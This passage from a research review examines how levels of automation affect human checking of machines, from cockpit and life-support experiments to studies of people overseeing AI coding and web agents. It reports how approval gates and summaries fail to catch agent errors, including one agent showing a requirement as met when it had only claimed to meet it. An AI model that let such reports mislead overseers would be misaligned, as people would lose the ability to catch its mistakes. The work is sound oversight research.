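| Running the morning instrument check | Agent | Execution | 5 | Nothing runs until the user has picked an element, set the parameters and clicked "run" |
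| Proposing and testing hypotheses as an "AI scientist" (hoped for) | Agent | All four | 8 or higher | The agent would choose, run and revise its own simulations with little human input |

These placings are judgments, and another person would probably move several of them by a level or two. The instrument check is the most debatable. Once the user clicks, a script written by the model controls the old software by itself, so the task would be near level 10 if the placing depended on the work done after the click. Level 5 fits better if it depends on who starts the action, which seems the right criterion for monitoring because the safety expert has to think about the element and the settings before anything happens.

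The table has no column for checkability because the framework doesn't include it. Polishing an email and finding themes in a survey both get a 4, although the email is much easier to check.

### Copilots and agents on the same scale

The table doesn't support treating "copilot" as a low degree of automation and "workflow agent" as a high one. The copilot that condenses papers and the agent that builds the Gantt chart have the same stage and level, since both read documents, decide what matters and leave every action to the person. The framework therefore can't predict from these names alone that staff check agents less than copilots.

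Some agents at Argonne worked at the earlier stages. Wagman and colleagues associate workflow agents with jobs that are mostly analysis. Of their survey respondents, 43 percent had tried using a language model to analyse data, 35 percent to merge, clean or format data, and 27 percent to make figures.

Some pairs have no ranking at all. Suppose a scientist asks a copilot to condense three hundred papers, while the safety expert clicks "run" on his instrument check. The copilot is at level 8 for analysis and does nothing at the later stages. The agent is only at level 5, but for execution, the last stage. Multiplying stage by level gives the copilot 2 × 8 = 16 and the agent 4 × 5 = 20, so the agent is more automated. Adding them gives the copilot 10 and the agent 9, so now the copilot is. Neither formula has anything to recommend it, because the levels have no unit. (If the check were at level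 10, the agent would rank higher under the postulates, so even the lack of a ranking depends on how someone reads the scale.)

An older distinction fits copilots and agents better. Engineers in Sheridan's laboratory separated *sharing* control, where the person and the computer work on a task at the same time, from *trading* control, where the person hands the task over and later gets it back. Copilot users mostly share control, while agent users mostly trade it. The distinction describes when the person and the computer work, but not how much of the work the computer does.

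Newer schemes sort AI agents by something close to this rhythm. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts these five levels and traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank. Feng and colleagues think the word "copilot" fits their lowest level, because the user plans the work and calls on the tool when she wants it. The copilot that condenses three hundred papers is therefore at the lowest level, even though it does nearly all of the reading.

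Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from an agent's capability. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has more autonomy than a highly capable agent that must consult its user before every action.

The same agent can therefore change level without any change to the model. Suppose an agent at a beamline proposes each scan and waits for the scientist to accept it, which is level 5 for action selection. If she later switches the approvals off, the agent runs each scan and reports it afterwards, which is level 7. The model, the instrument and the error rate stay the same. Comparing these two settings is therefore much cleaner for a researcher than comparing a copilot with an agent, since at Argonne those two kinds of tool mostly did different jobs.

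An agent's level also depends on the size of the step being rated. If the scientist approves a plan of 12 scans once, at the start, the agent is at level 5 for the plan and level 7 for each scan. When she approves the plan, she sees the intended range of every scan but cannot see problems that arise later, such as a failure in the fourth scan.

Whether approval gates are worth the trouble depends on how well people read what they approve. In the earlier invented example, an agent had a 2 percent chance of error at each of 12 steps, and a final review that caught 40 percent of flawed runs let through 12.9 percent of all runs with an error in them. Now replace the final review with a gate at every step, where the user sees and can correct that step's work, and let *g* be the share of errors she catches there. The chance that a run still ends up flawed is

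1 − (1 − 0.02 × (1 − *g*))^12

If she catches 80 percent of the errors, 4.7 percent of runs end up flawed. If she catches only 20 percent because she has started to click without reading, 17.6 percent end up flawed, which is worse than with the final review. The two methods leave the same share of runs flawed when she catches about 43 percent. The agent counts as level 5 in all of these cases.

### Four predictions

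The framework and the research on complacency together support four predictions about laboratory staff. All four assume equally skilled people doing the same task, and the first three also assume equally reliable tools. The levels have no unit, so the predictions give the direction of a change but not its size.

1. Monitoring falls as the degree of automation rises. Given two tools that the postulates can rank, people will inspect a smaller share of the relevant information with the more automated one, and will notice a smaller share of its errors. The prediction fails if they check both tools equally well, or the more automated one better. It doesn't apply to pairs without a ranking, such as the literature copilot and the instrument check.

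2. The sharpest fall comes between analysis and action selection. A person who has to choose the next step has a reason to look at the evidence, and that reason disappears when the choice arrives ready-made. The FAA's design standard makes a similar assumption when it requires an active role for users at every level, on the grounds that people can't stay aware of a system passively. A later meta-analysis of experiments with conventional automation also pointed to this boundary. At Argonne, a model that described the scattering data and left the 20 parameters to the data scientist should keep him checking much more than one that set them for him. An even decline across the stages would count against the prediction, and so would a steeper drop somewhere else.

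3. Approval gates preserve detection. People who use an agent at level 5 will catch more of its errors than people who use the same agent at level 7. This follows from the first prediction, but it deserves its own test because a gate is something a laboratory can actually add or remove. It could easily be false if people approve by reflex. Equal detection rates with and without the gate would refute it.

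4. High reliability lowers checking at any level. A tool that is right 99 percent of the time will get less checking than one that is right 90 percent of the time, whether it suggests or acts. Sensible people would behave this way too. With ten hours at stake and a check that finds 80 percent of errors, the cost rule justifies up to 48 minutes of checking for the less reliable tool and just under 5 minutes for the better one, so only a drop below that would suggest complacency. Reliability also gets in the way of testing the first prediction in ordinary use. Laboratories are likely to give a tool more freedom as it improves, and then nobody can tell which of the two changes made people check less. An experiment can separate them by giving people the same agent with and without approvals, at error rates of 2 and 10 percent. If checking followed the error rate and ignored the approvals, knowing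 the level would add nothing to knowing how often the tool is wrong.

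## Experiments with operators of conventional automation

All four predictions are about what people do when a machine might be wrong, and researchers have tested this with conventional automation since the early 1990s. They give someone a simulated cockpit or control room, let the automation work for a while and then make it fail. Some studies count how many of the failures people notice. Others measure how much people checked or what they knew about the state of the system, and many measure how well people did the job by hand once the automation had stopped. A higher level of automation can worsen one of these results without affecting the others.

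### Watching a machine while doing other work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems, and they had to notice any malfunctions the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught was constant for some people, either low or high, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were detecting substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people with the changing one.

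The difference disappeared when people had nothing to do except monitor. They then detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability changed. The routine did the same job in both situations, so its level of automation can't explain why people monitored it so much better when they had no other task. A scientist who watches an agent work may catch most of its errors. But she presumably wanted an agent so that she could do other work, such as writing a paper, and she may then catch far fewer.

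The result also complicates the prediction that high reliability lowers checking. Some people with a constant routine had a consistently poor one, so steadiness seems to have mattered as well as quality. A plausible reason is that when a routine's error rate keeps changing, earlier estimates of *p* soon become unreliable, which gives people reason to keep checking. Moray and Inagaki's objection applies here too, because a count of missed failures doesn't measure how often anyone looked.

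### Checking a diagnosis

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) also recorded which readings participants clicked to open. Their 56 engineering students ran the same kind of simulated life-support system that Bahner and colleagues had used. Each student trained for several hours and passed a test on the possible faults. Fourteen students then diagnosed and repaired every fault by hand, while three other groups of 14 each had a different aid. The researchers told these three groups that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

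The aids gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row over two hours and then a false one. The table shows how long students took to order a repair while the aid was right, and how many followed the false diagnosis.

| What the aid did | Average time to order a repair | Followed the false diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosed the fault | 28.3 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosed it and listed the actions to take | 28.5 seconds | 7 of 14 |
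| Diagnosed it and carried out the actions once the student confirmed | 20.9 seconds | 5 of 14 |

In the group without an aid, 13 of the 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly. Students therefore did worse with a wrong aid than with none, but they did no worse when that aid was more automated.

The verification ratio followed much the same pattern. For the readings that students needed, it averaged 93.5 percent, with no reliable difference between the aids and no decline over the two hours. Students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but unnecessary, as a sensible operator probably would.

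The prediction that monitoring falls as automation rises fits these results poorly, although the groups were small. Even detection rates of 3 of 14 and 9 of 14 would fall just short of a significant difference by Fisher's exact test (*p* = 0.054), so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on detection.

All three aids also gave the same diagnosis. They differed only in how much they did afterwards, which seems to have given students little reason to check the diagnosis less. By analogy, a scientist might check an agent's background range about as carefully as a copilot's suggestion, as long as the agent reports the range and she can inspect it just as easily.

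The degree of automation did affect checking when checking was laborious. Students could verify the simplest diagnoses by opening two readings, and they completed 97.6 percent of the necessary steps. The hardest diagnoses also required them to intervene in the system twice and watch what happened. On those, students with the most automated aid completed fewer steps than the other two groups. Most of them opened the readings but tended to skip the interventions, perhaps because only their aid never required them to operate the controls during a repair.

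Many checks on an agent's work are this laborious. To find out whether a background range distorts the peak widths, the scientist has to refit the data with another range, because she can't see the distortion in the plot. If agent users behave like the students, they will skip refitting the data before they skip looking at the plot.

Two earlier experiments that Manzey and colleagues summarise did find a difference between supporting analysis and supporting action selection. In 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder gave pilots in a simulator an aid for dealing with in-flight icing. One version identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and the other also recommended a response. When the information was wrong, both versions led to worse decisions than no aid. The version with recommendations did more harm, even though the pilots could feel from the aircraft's movements that something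 didn't fit. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in simulated military command decisions, where wrong advice did the most damage when the aid recommended a single best choice.

These experiments support the prediction that monitoring falls most sharply when a machine starts choosing the action. The students in the life-support simulation didn't show such a fall, possibly because they had clear instructions to verify and readings that showed whether the automation was right. The pilots decided under time pressure and had to weigh a physical sensation against an explicit recommendation. A scientist with three hours of beamline time left may be in a situation more like the pilots' than the students'.

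### Looking at the evidence and missing it

Of the 18 students who followed the false diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Bahner and colleagues had seen only a few such cases. In the log files, students who caught the error spent more time than usual on each reading, as if they had noticed something was off. Those who missed it spent the same time on each reading as they did when the diagnosis was correct.

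Manzey and colleagues followed this up with 88 other students, all using the most automated aid. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected a false diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had been. Of the eleven students who accepted it, six had not opened all the necessary readings, and four had opened them all but couldn't correctly report what they showed. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the false diagnosis implied, although the display had shown it to be much lower. The other student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid but followed it anyway. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, four couldn't recall the readings.

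A record of clicks therefore shows where people looked, but not whether they took in what they saw. A laboratory that logs whether staff open an agent's files before accepting its work would have the same problem and would count those four students as careful.

The same experiment found that seeing the aid fail early made a large difference. Half the students received a false diagnosis at the start of the session, and the other half received only correct ones until the end.

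| Earlier experience | Necessary readings opened | Followed the final false diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No earlier failure | 92.0% | 9 of 44 |
| One earlier failure | 97.4% | 2 of 44 |

The percentages for readings come only from the half of the students who had the longer session. Trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly as correct diagnoses accumulated, but checking stayed high throughout. Six students followed the false diagnosis after five correct ones in a row, and five did after 20, so a longer run of success did not make this error more common. These results give little support to the idea that people steadily become less vigilant as a machine keeps being right, although two hours is a short time for that to happen.

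A laboratory could easily reproduce the early failure by giving new users an agent's report that contains a known error, but nobody can tell from a two-hour session whether the effect would last two months.

### Approvals and vetoes

Even the most automated of these aids waited for the student's confirmation, so the experiments don't test what happens when someone removes an approval gate. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) comes closer to testing this. Twelve experienced pilots steered a flight simulator and watched a panel of five lights and four gauges while a computer dealt with ground targets. In one condition, the computer found each target and the pilot decided whether to fire. In the other, the computer also fired, with no input from the pilot. The experiment had the computer choose the wrong weapon for the last target in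 each automated trial.

The pilots noticed the computer's errors almost every time, with only one mistake about them in the fully automated condition. This is weak evidence against the prediction that approval gates preserve detection, because the setup would have kept most people watching. Each trial lasted six minutes and had six targets, and Hancock had told the pilots beforehand that they would have to report how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly. All the pilots got this instruction, so the experiment can't show how much it helped, but asking staff to answer a specific question about an agent's run is easy to try.

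Pilots took longer to respond to a light or gauge when the computer fired by itself (3.81 seconds) than when they made the decision (3.28 seconds). But they steered more accurately in the fully automated condition, so Hancock warns against recommending a design based on one measure.

In 2002, Lorenz and colleagues used the life-support simulation to compare an aid that recommended repairs (level 4 on the ten-level scale) with one that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them within a fixed time (level 6). Operators with the veto spent more time cross-checking the diagnosis, the opposite of what the framework predicts. But Manzey and colleagues point out that these operators couldn't save time by accepting quickly, because the delay was fixed. The delay itself may have caused the extra checking. If so, an agent that waits two minutes before acting might get more scrutiny than one that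 acts as soon as someone clicks "yes".

### Taking over by hand

Much of the evidence for the out-of-the-loop problem concerns what happens after the automation stops. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task with an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists) and then made the system fail. People who had been using it took longer to make decisions by hand, and the slowdown came with low situation awareness. The effect varied with how much control people had kept, and according to Manzey and colleagues, the greatest loss came in a group whose system proposed decisions and carried them out with the person's consent. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on the problem to passively receiving an answer.

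Their explanation fits the prediction about action selection well, since choosing an action is active work. However, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and David Kaber, reports that 30 participants in a dynamic control task had higher situation awareness when the machine made the decisions. Perhaps people who didn't have to decide could pay more attention to what was going on.

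The students in the life-support simulation also had to work by hand again at the end. Those whose aid had only diagnosed faults, or diagnosed them and listed actions, kept the oxygen level in range better than they had at the start, probably because they had been practising. Those whose aid had carried out the repairs did slightly worse than at the start. All three groups diagnosed faults as well as before, so the third group got worse only at the part of the job that the aid had taken over completely.

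Return-to-manual performance matters to a laboratory when its agent is unavailable and staff have to fit peaks themselves. It doesn't measure whether they would notice a bad fit while the agent is working, because everyone in a return-to-manual test knows that the automation has stopped, whereas staff aren't told when an agent uses a wrong background range.

### Pooling 18 experiments

By 2014, a German and American team had enough experiments to conduct the meta-analysis that Jamieson and Skraaning later challenged. The team found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported effect sizes in a form the team could use, so it worked with ranks.

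For each experiment, the team ranked the conditions from least to most automated, with manual work at zero. It then ranked the same conditions by outcome and treated two conditions as tied unless they differed significantly. Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. Take every possible pair of conditions. Let *C* be the number of pairs in which the more automated condition also has the higher outcome, *D* the number in which it has the lower outcome, *N* the total number of pairs and *T* the number tied on outcome. If no two conditions have the same degree of automation, then

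τ = (*C* − *D*) ÷ √(*N* × (*N* − *T*))

Tau runs from −1, where the outcome falls with every step up in automation, to +1, where it rises with every step.

In the life-support experiment, for example, operators returning to manual work performed equally well after using either of the two less automated aids and worse after using the most automated one. Of the three pairs of aids, one is tied and two link more automation with a worse outcome, so τ = −2 ÷ √(3 × 2) = −0.816, the value in the meta-analysis.

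The team then took a simple average of the taus for each outcome.

| Outcome | Experiments | Rose with automation | No clear change | Fell with automation | Average tau |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 | +0.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 | −0.24 |

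The benefit while the automation works is clear, but the harms are less certain. The team used one-tailed tests, which detect effects only in the expected direction, and got *p* values of 0.031 for return-to-manual performance and 0.049 for situation awareness. A two-tailed test would double both and put them above the usual limit of 0.05. The averages also give an experiment with a dozen participants the same weight as one with a hundred, and they count a real effect that a small experiment failed to detect as no change.

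The team counted missed errors under situation awareness, together with questionnaires and tests of people's knowledge of the system's state. The loss of situation awareness is the weaker of the two harmful effects, and some of it may have little to do with the degree of automation. The life-support experiment has a tau of −0.707 in that column, although the share of students who followed the false diagnosis did not differ between the aids. The formula gives exactly that value when the three aids tie and the manual group does better than all of them (−3 ÷ √(6 × 3)). A laboratory choosing between a copilot and an agent already plans to use some automation, so a difference between automation and none won't help it much with that choice.

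Across six experiments that compared support for analysis with support for action, the meta-analysis reported an average of −0.90 for return-to-manual performance, and the team concluded that a critical boundary lies between analysing information and selecting an action. But only two of the six measured return-to-manual performance: the life-support experiment (−0.816) and another from the same Berlin group (−1).

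The life-support experiment doesn't show a drop at that boundary. Students whose aid selected actions did as well by hand afterwards as students whose aid only analysed the fault, and students did worse when the aid also carried out the actions. That leaves one experiment. For situation awareness, three of the six experiments have a value (0, 0 and −0.707), and their average of −0.24 is slightly weaker than the average for all 11 experiments.

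The boundary may still exist. The pilots with the icing aid and the participants in the military simulation relied more on wrong advice when the machine recommended an action, and neither experiment contributed to the situation-awareness average. Although there are only two of them, these experiments are better evidence for the prediction about monitoring than the −0.90 is.

### Students and professionals

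Jamieson and Skraaning object that most of the participants were students who had learned an artificial task in a few hours. They list the only four of the 18 experiments that used anyone else. The participants in those four were air traffic controllers, airline pilots and two groups of military personnel, at least one of which was working outside its speciality. Jamieson and Skraaning added their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scope simulator, a working replica of an entire control room.

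The experiments showed little sign of the expected trade-off. More automation did not change the nuclear operators' performance or workload, and it improved their situation awareness, with a large effect across four levels of automation. Three of the other four experiments measured situation awareness, and none of the three found a clear change. The meta-analysis's averages for situation awareness follow the same pattern, at −0.40 for the eight experiments with students and zero for the three with other participants.

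This is good evidence against applying the student results to control rooms without further testing, but weaker evidence that professionals are safe from the out-of-the-loop problem. Their table has no return-to-manual result for the nuclear operators, and of the other professional groups only the air traffic controllers have one, which is zero. It also doesn't give a detection rate for errors made by the automation, which matters because a crew can understand the plant very well and still accept a wrong step from an automated procedure.

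They also complain that practitioners find levels hard to use. Several airlines wrote policies that defined levels of automation for their pilots but later dropped them, because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off in combinations that don't fit an ordered scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, the speaker asked whether anyone had found the concept useful, and nobody said yes.

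Jamieson and Skraaning were responding to an article by Kaber. By their account, Kaber had already accepted that experiments on levels of automation gave inconsistent results and that research should move closer to real working conditions. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes other criticisms that Kaber lists, including that levels "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes". Kaber still wanted to keep the framework because designers find it handy and have nothing better, and hoped that more finely divided levels would predict more. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail can fix a concept that has predicted so little. Wickens, in the 2017 article described earlier, kept the trade-off as the framework's central theory.

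Both sides could be right about different people, and national laboratory staff don't fully match either group. A scientist who asks for a fit to her own X-ray data knows the subject as well as a nuclear operator knows the plant, and probably knows roughly what the answer should look like. But nuclear operators are also licensed, train regularly for failures and work in crews. The researchers in O'Brien and colleagues' survey nearly always checked AI-written code on their own, and probably few laboratories have trained staff for agent failures the way nuclear plants train operators for plant failures. Even the Berlin students were better prepared for failures, since they had studied every fault that could occur.

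The same person can also be an expert in one part of a task and a beginner in another. The safety expert at Argonne was a professional when he read his instruments' results, but closer to a student when he read the Python script that produced them. The findings on professionals may therefore apply to errors that show up as a strange measurement, and the findings on students to errors that stay in the code.

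### Where drivers look

Cars let researchers study experienced people who use automation every day. With partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants that compared partially automated driving with ordinary driving.

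Drivers looked away from the road more when the automation was on. The effect was medium-sized (0.51 standard deviations) and did not differ reliably between simulators and real roads. Vasta and Biondi found no sign that journals had favoured positive results on this question. Drivers' overall mental workload was not lower, so easier driving alone can't explain the change in where they looked.

The results for side tasks, such as using a phone, depended on the setting. In simulators, drivers did many more of them with automation (0.76 standard deviations), but that figure comes from only three groups of participants. In seven groups on real roads, the difference was 0.11 and not statistically significant. Drivers may well take into account that using a phone in a simulator can't hurt anyone. Experiments on AI tools have the same weakness if a missed error has no consequences for the participant.

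These studies compare automation with no automation, so they don't show whether monitoring keeps falling as the degree of automation rises. They also measure where people looked rather than whether they noticed a hazard, and the students who opened the right readings but missed the error show that people can look in the right place and still miss a problem. Drivers also have to be looking at the moment something happens, while staff can still check an agent's report an hour later.

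The studies separate job skill from experience with the automation. In two of the on-road studies, with 32 and 23 drivers, those who already knew the system gave more attention to side tasks while it was on. Everyone in these studies could drive, so driving skill alone did not keep their attention on the road. If laboratory staff behave similarly, a trial in the first week of a new agent would overstate how closely they will check it after six months, even when they know the science well.

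## Experiments with users of AI copilots and agents

Few experiments with language-model tools follow the older design, in which people did the same job at several levels of automation until the machine failed. Some compare a copilot with an agent without planting errors, while others plant errors at a single level of automation. One experiment, with 248 people and six everyday tasks, comes close to combining planted errors with a comparison of levels.

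### Copilots compared with agents

In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) had 20 students solve one programming problem with GitHub Copilot and another of the same type with OpenHands, an open-source agent that edits files and runs code by itself. All the students already used Copilot at least weekly, but none had used a coding agent before. They had 40 minutes with each tool. The problems were realistic and hard, such as adding a feature to a widely used plotting package.

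Students solved 25 percent of the problems correctly with Copilot and 60 percent with the agent (*p* = 0.02). A correct solution took 25.1 minutes of their own time with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with the agent. But 55 percent said they understood Copilot's output better, though this preference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.07).

The gain in performance matches the pre-2015 meta-analysis, in which more automation improved performance when the automation worked. But the experiment has no detection rate, because Chen and colleagues planted no errors and did not report whether students knew that their solutions were wrong. A student who ran out of time, and so knew the job was unfinished, counts as failing the task, and so does one who missed an error and confidently handed in broken code.

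The 12.5 minutes may also leave out some checking. Chen and colleagues measured the gaps between the agent's last action before a student's message and its first action after that message. If a student read the finished code for ten minutes and sent no further message, those minutes would not count.

The way students tested the code is more informative. They always ran Copilot's code themselves, but they tended to ask the agent to run the code and explain what it had changed. One student had to ask the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file. This gives some support to prediction 1 (monitoring falls as the degree of automation rises), since these students handed over part of the checking along with the work. But nobody knows how many errors these habits let through.

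An experiment with office software had the opposite result for performance. Khurana, Su and colleagues (*Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me*, 2025) built two assistants for Google Sheets and for Figma, a program for designing web pages and app screens. One tried to do the whole task from a typed request. The other gave illustrated instructions and automated only the trivial steps, when the user clicked a button. Twenty people used both. On average they completed 35 percent of the spreadsheet work with full automation and 88.5 percent with the guided version. In Figma, which was new to all of them, they completed 20 and 55 percent.

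Participants made 192 trial-and-error attempts with the fully automated assistant, and about three-quarters of these involved undoing its mistakes. They made 89 attempts with the guided assistant, and only 15 percent of those corrected the automation. Participants noticed many of the fully automated assistant's errors, but these were often obvious, such as colouring a whole spreadsheet instead of the values above 40 in one column.

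The fully automated assistant was also much less reliable. It looked for a single function to carry out, so it could fail when a request had several parts, as the tasks did. Khurana and colleagues therefore changed both the level of automation and the error rate, and their results can't show which mattered. Still, about half the participants said the step-by-step instructions helped them verify the automation, which is the kind of benefit the framework predicts from keeping people involved.

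### Taking part in an agent's plan and actions

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) came closest to testing the framework because it varied the level of automation while keeping the agent the same. The researchers recruited 248 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each person used an agent based on GPT-3.5 for six tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The tasks were simulated, so no money moved.

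The agent wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action. Some participants could edit the plan, while others had to accept it. Within each of these groups, some participants approved, corrected or replaced each action before the agent carried it out (about level 5 on the ten-level scale), while others saw only what the agent had done (about level 7). This gave four groups of about 60 people each.

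Participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution. He and colleagues scored an answer as calibrated if the person trusted a good plan or execution, or distrusted a bad one. The table shows averages over the six tasks. The figures for trust in the result exclude cases where a participant's edits had made the plan worse.

| Planning | Execution | Calibrated trust in the plan | Calibrated trust in the result | Plan quality (1 to 5) | Correct results |
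| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic | Automatic | 0.51 | 0.66 | 3.8 | 54% |
| Automatic | User approves | 0.50 | 0.65 | 3.8 | 53% |
| User edits | Automatic | 0.50 | 0.64 | 3.6 | 47% |
| User edits | User approves | 0.50 | 0.65 | 3.7 | 56% |

Calibrated trust hardly changed with people's involvement, which counts against prediction 1. People who took part in planning or execution were no better at judging the outcome than people who watched the agent do everything.

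The scores for the plan are also very low. Three of the six original plans were good and three were flawed, so someone who trusted every plan without reading it would score 0.5. For the results, the two groups that could not edit the plan did a little better than blind trust. They scored 0.66 and 0.65, compared with 0.54 and 0.53 for trusting everything, a margin of 0.12 both with and without approvals.

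Editing made plans slightly worse on average, because changes to an already perfect plan could only damage it. In the alarm task, the agent got the right result 95 percent of the time on its own and 75 percent when carrying out a plan that the participant could edit. Involvement also made the work more demanding and participants less confident.

Approving the actions significantly improved the results only in the Japan trip task. The currency task shows why it didn't help in the others.

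The currency request was to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent's plan had two main steps, logging in and making the exchanges, with each exchange listed as a smaller step under the second. Since the agent turned each main step into a single action, it logged in, bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Participants who could edit the plan could prevent this by clicking a button that split the second step in two, and 10 to 13 percent of them ended up with the right result. Nobody who couldn't edit the plan did, even if they approved every action. The purchase they approved was correct, but they had no way to add the missing sale.

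In the trip task, the plan was fine but the agent made a mistake while carrying it out. It drew up several itineraries and usually selected route 1, although route 2 matched the request, and then booked hotels for the wrong route. This time the mistake appeared on the screen as an action waiting for approval, so the participant could reject it. With the agent's own plan, 23 percent of people who approved each action got the right trip, compared with 6 percent of those who didn't, so most people got the wrong trip even with approvals.

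An approval gate shows the user what the agent is about to do, so it can reveal wrong actions much more easily than missing ones. If the agent in the X-ray example asked for approval of every peak fit, the scientist might reject a bad fit, but she would never see a request about the three files the agent had dropped.

The currency task also provides a detection rate, although He and colleagues did not present it as one. Every result was wrong in the two groups that could not edit the plan, so calibrated trust in the result is the share of people who distrusted a wrong result. That share was 48 percent among people who only saw what the agent had done and 44 percent among people who approved each action. The groups were small, so approvals could plausibly have lowered detection by as much as 21 percentage points or raised it by as much as 13. This contradicts prediction 3 (approval gates preserve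 detection), at least for an error of omission and if the predicted benefit is large.

Both groups were much worse at spotting the problem in advance. Only 11 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other had distrusted the currency plan, even though it already contained the flaw. People may find it easier to notice that one of two requested exchanges hasn't happened than to work out from a plan that it won't.

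The results for the trip to Japan partly support prediction 3. Approvals raised the share of correct trips by 17 points, but calibrated trust barely changed (0.37 without approvals and 0.38 with them). It may be that about as many people noticed the wrong route with or without approvals, and that approvals let some of them fix it. If so, an approval gate could be worth having because it lets people fix errors before they do damage, even if it doesn't help them notice more errors.

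These figures have some weaknesses. A person can distrust a bank transfer without having found anything wrong with it. The scores for trust in the plan depend on experts' ratings of the plan rather than on the outcome. The experts rated the credit card plan as flawed, but the agent carried it out correctly 78 percent of the time when nobody intervened. People who trusted that plan were therefore usually right about the outcome but still counted as miscalibrated.

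Everyone also started with a plan the agent had written, so the experiment can't test prediction 2 (the sharpest fall comes between analysis and action selection). Testing it would require a group that got only an analysis and chose the actions themselves.

### Checking an agent's finished work

If people often miss errors while approving an agent's steps, a laboratory might ask them to inspect the finished work instead. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied both approaches with Magentic-UI, a research agent that uses a web browser. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

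In the first study, participants could edit the agent's plan, watch the browser live and take over, and the agent asked for approval before irreversible actions. They still finished with a wrong result in 16 of 31 completed attempts. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three reached the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but trusted it anyway.

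In the other two studies, the agent had already answered a question and participants only had to judge whether the answer was right. The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants identified 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a summary linked to screenshots, and 65 percent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was tested on different questions, which may account for some of the difference.

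People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it looks the same whether or not the agent carried out each step properly. For example, "subtract the background, fit the peaks, plot the widths" is a good plan even if the agent used the wrong background range.

The third study built the checklist into the full record of the agent's actions and compared this with the ordinary display, this time using a balanced set of questions. Overall accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent with the checklist. Judging from the reported averages, however, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54 percent) with each display, so the whole improvement came from rejecting fewer right answers. They found errors faster with the checklist, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident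 with the checklist that the answer was right (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed, since one could appear beside a requirement that the agent had only claimed to meet.

A later experiment, reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), recorded where such checks go wrong. The researchers asked 36 people who could program in Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed an automatic test, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the test but contained a hidden error. The researchers had told participants that the test covered only basic functions.

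Participants recognised 32 of the 71 hidden errors (45 percent) and fixed 28 (39 percent). For most of the others, they did some checking but still missed the error. The table shows the main route to finding an error, and participants fixed two more in other ways.

| How far the participant got | Tasks, out of 71 |
| --- | --- |
| Did any check beyond the automatic test | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
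| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed the error | 26 |

In one task, the agent had to write code that added up a customer's charges, and the planted error made the code ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal the error. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Someone who instead tried ten examples without refunds would have done more checking but still missed it.

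The Berlin students who opened every reading and still followed a false diagnosis had a related problem, but they knew which readings were relevant, whereas participants here had to work out for themselves what might be wrong. In 23 tasks they made only a generic check, such as asking the agent to check its own code. A laboratory that recorded whether staff had tested an agent's code would have counted 92 percent of these cases as checked, about twice the detection rate.

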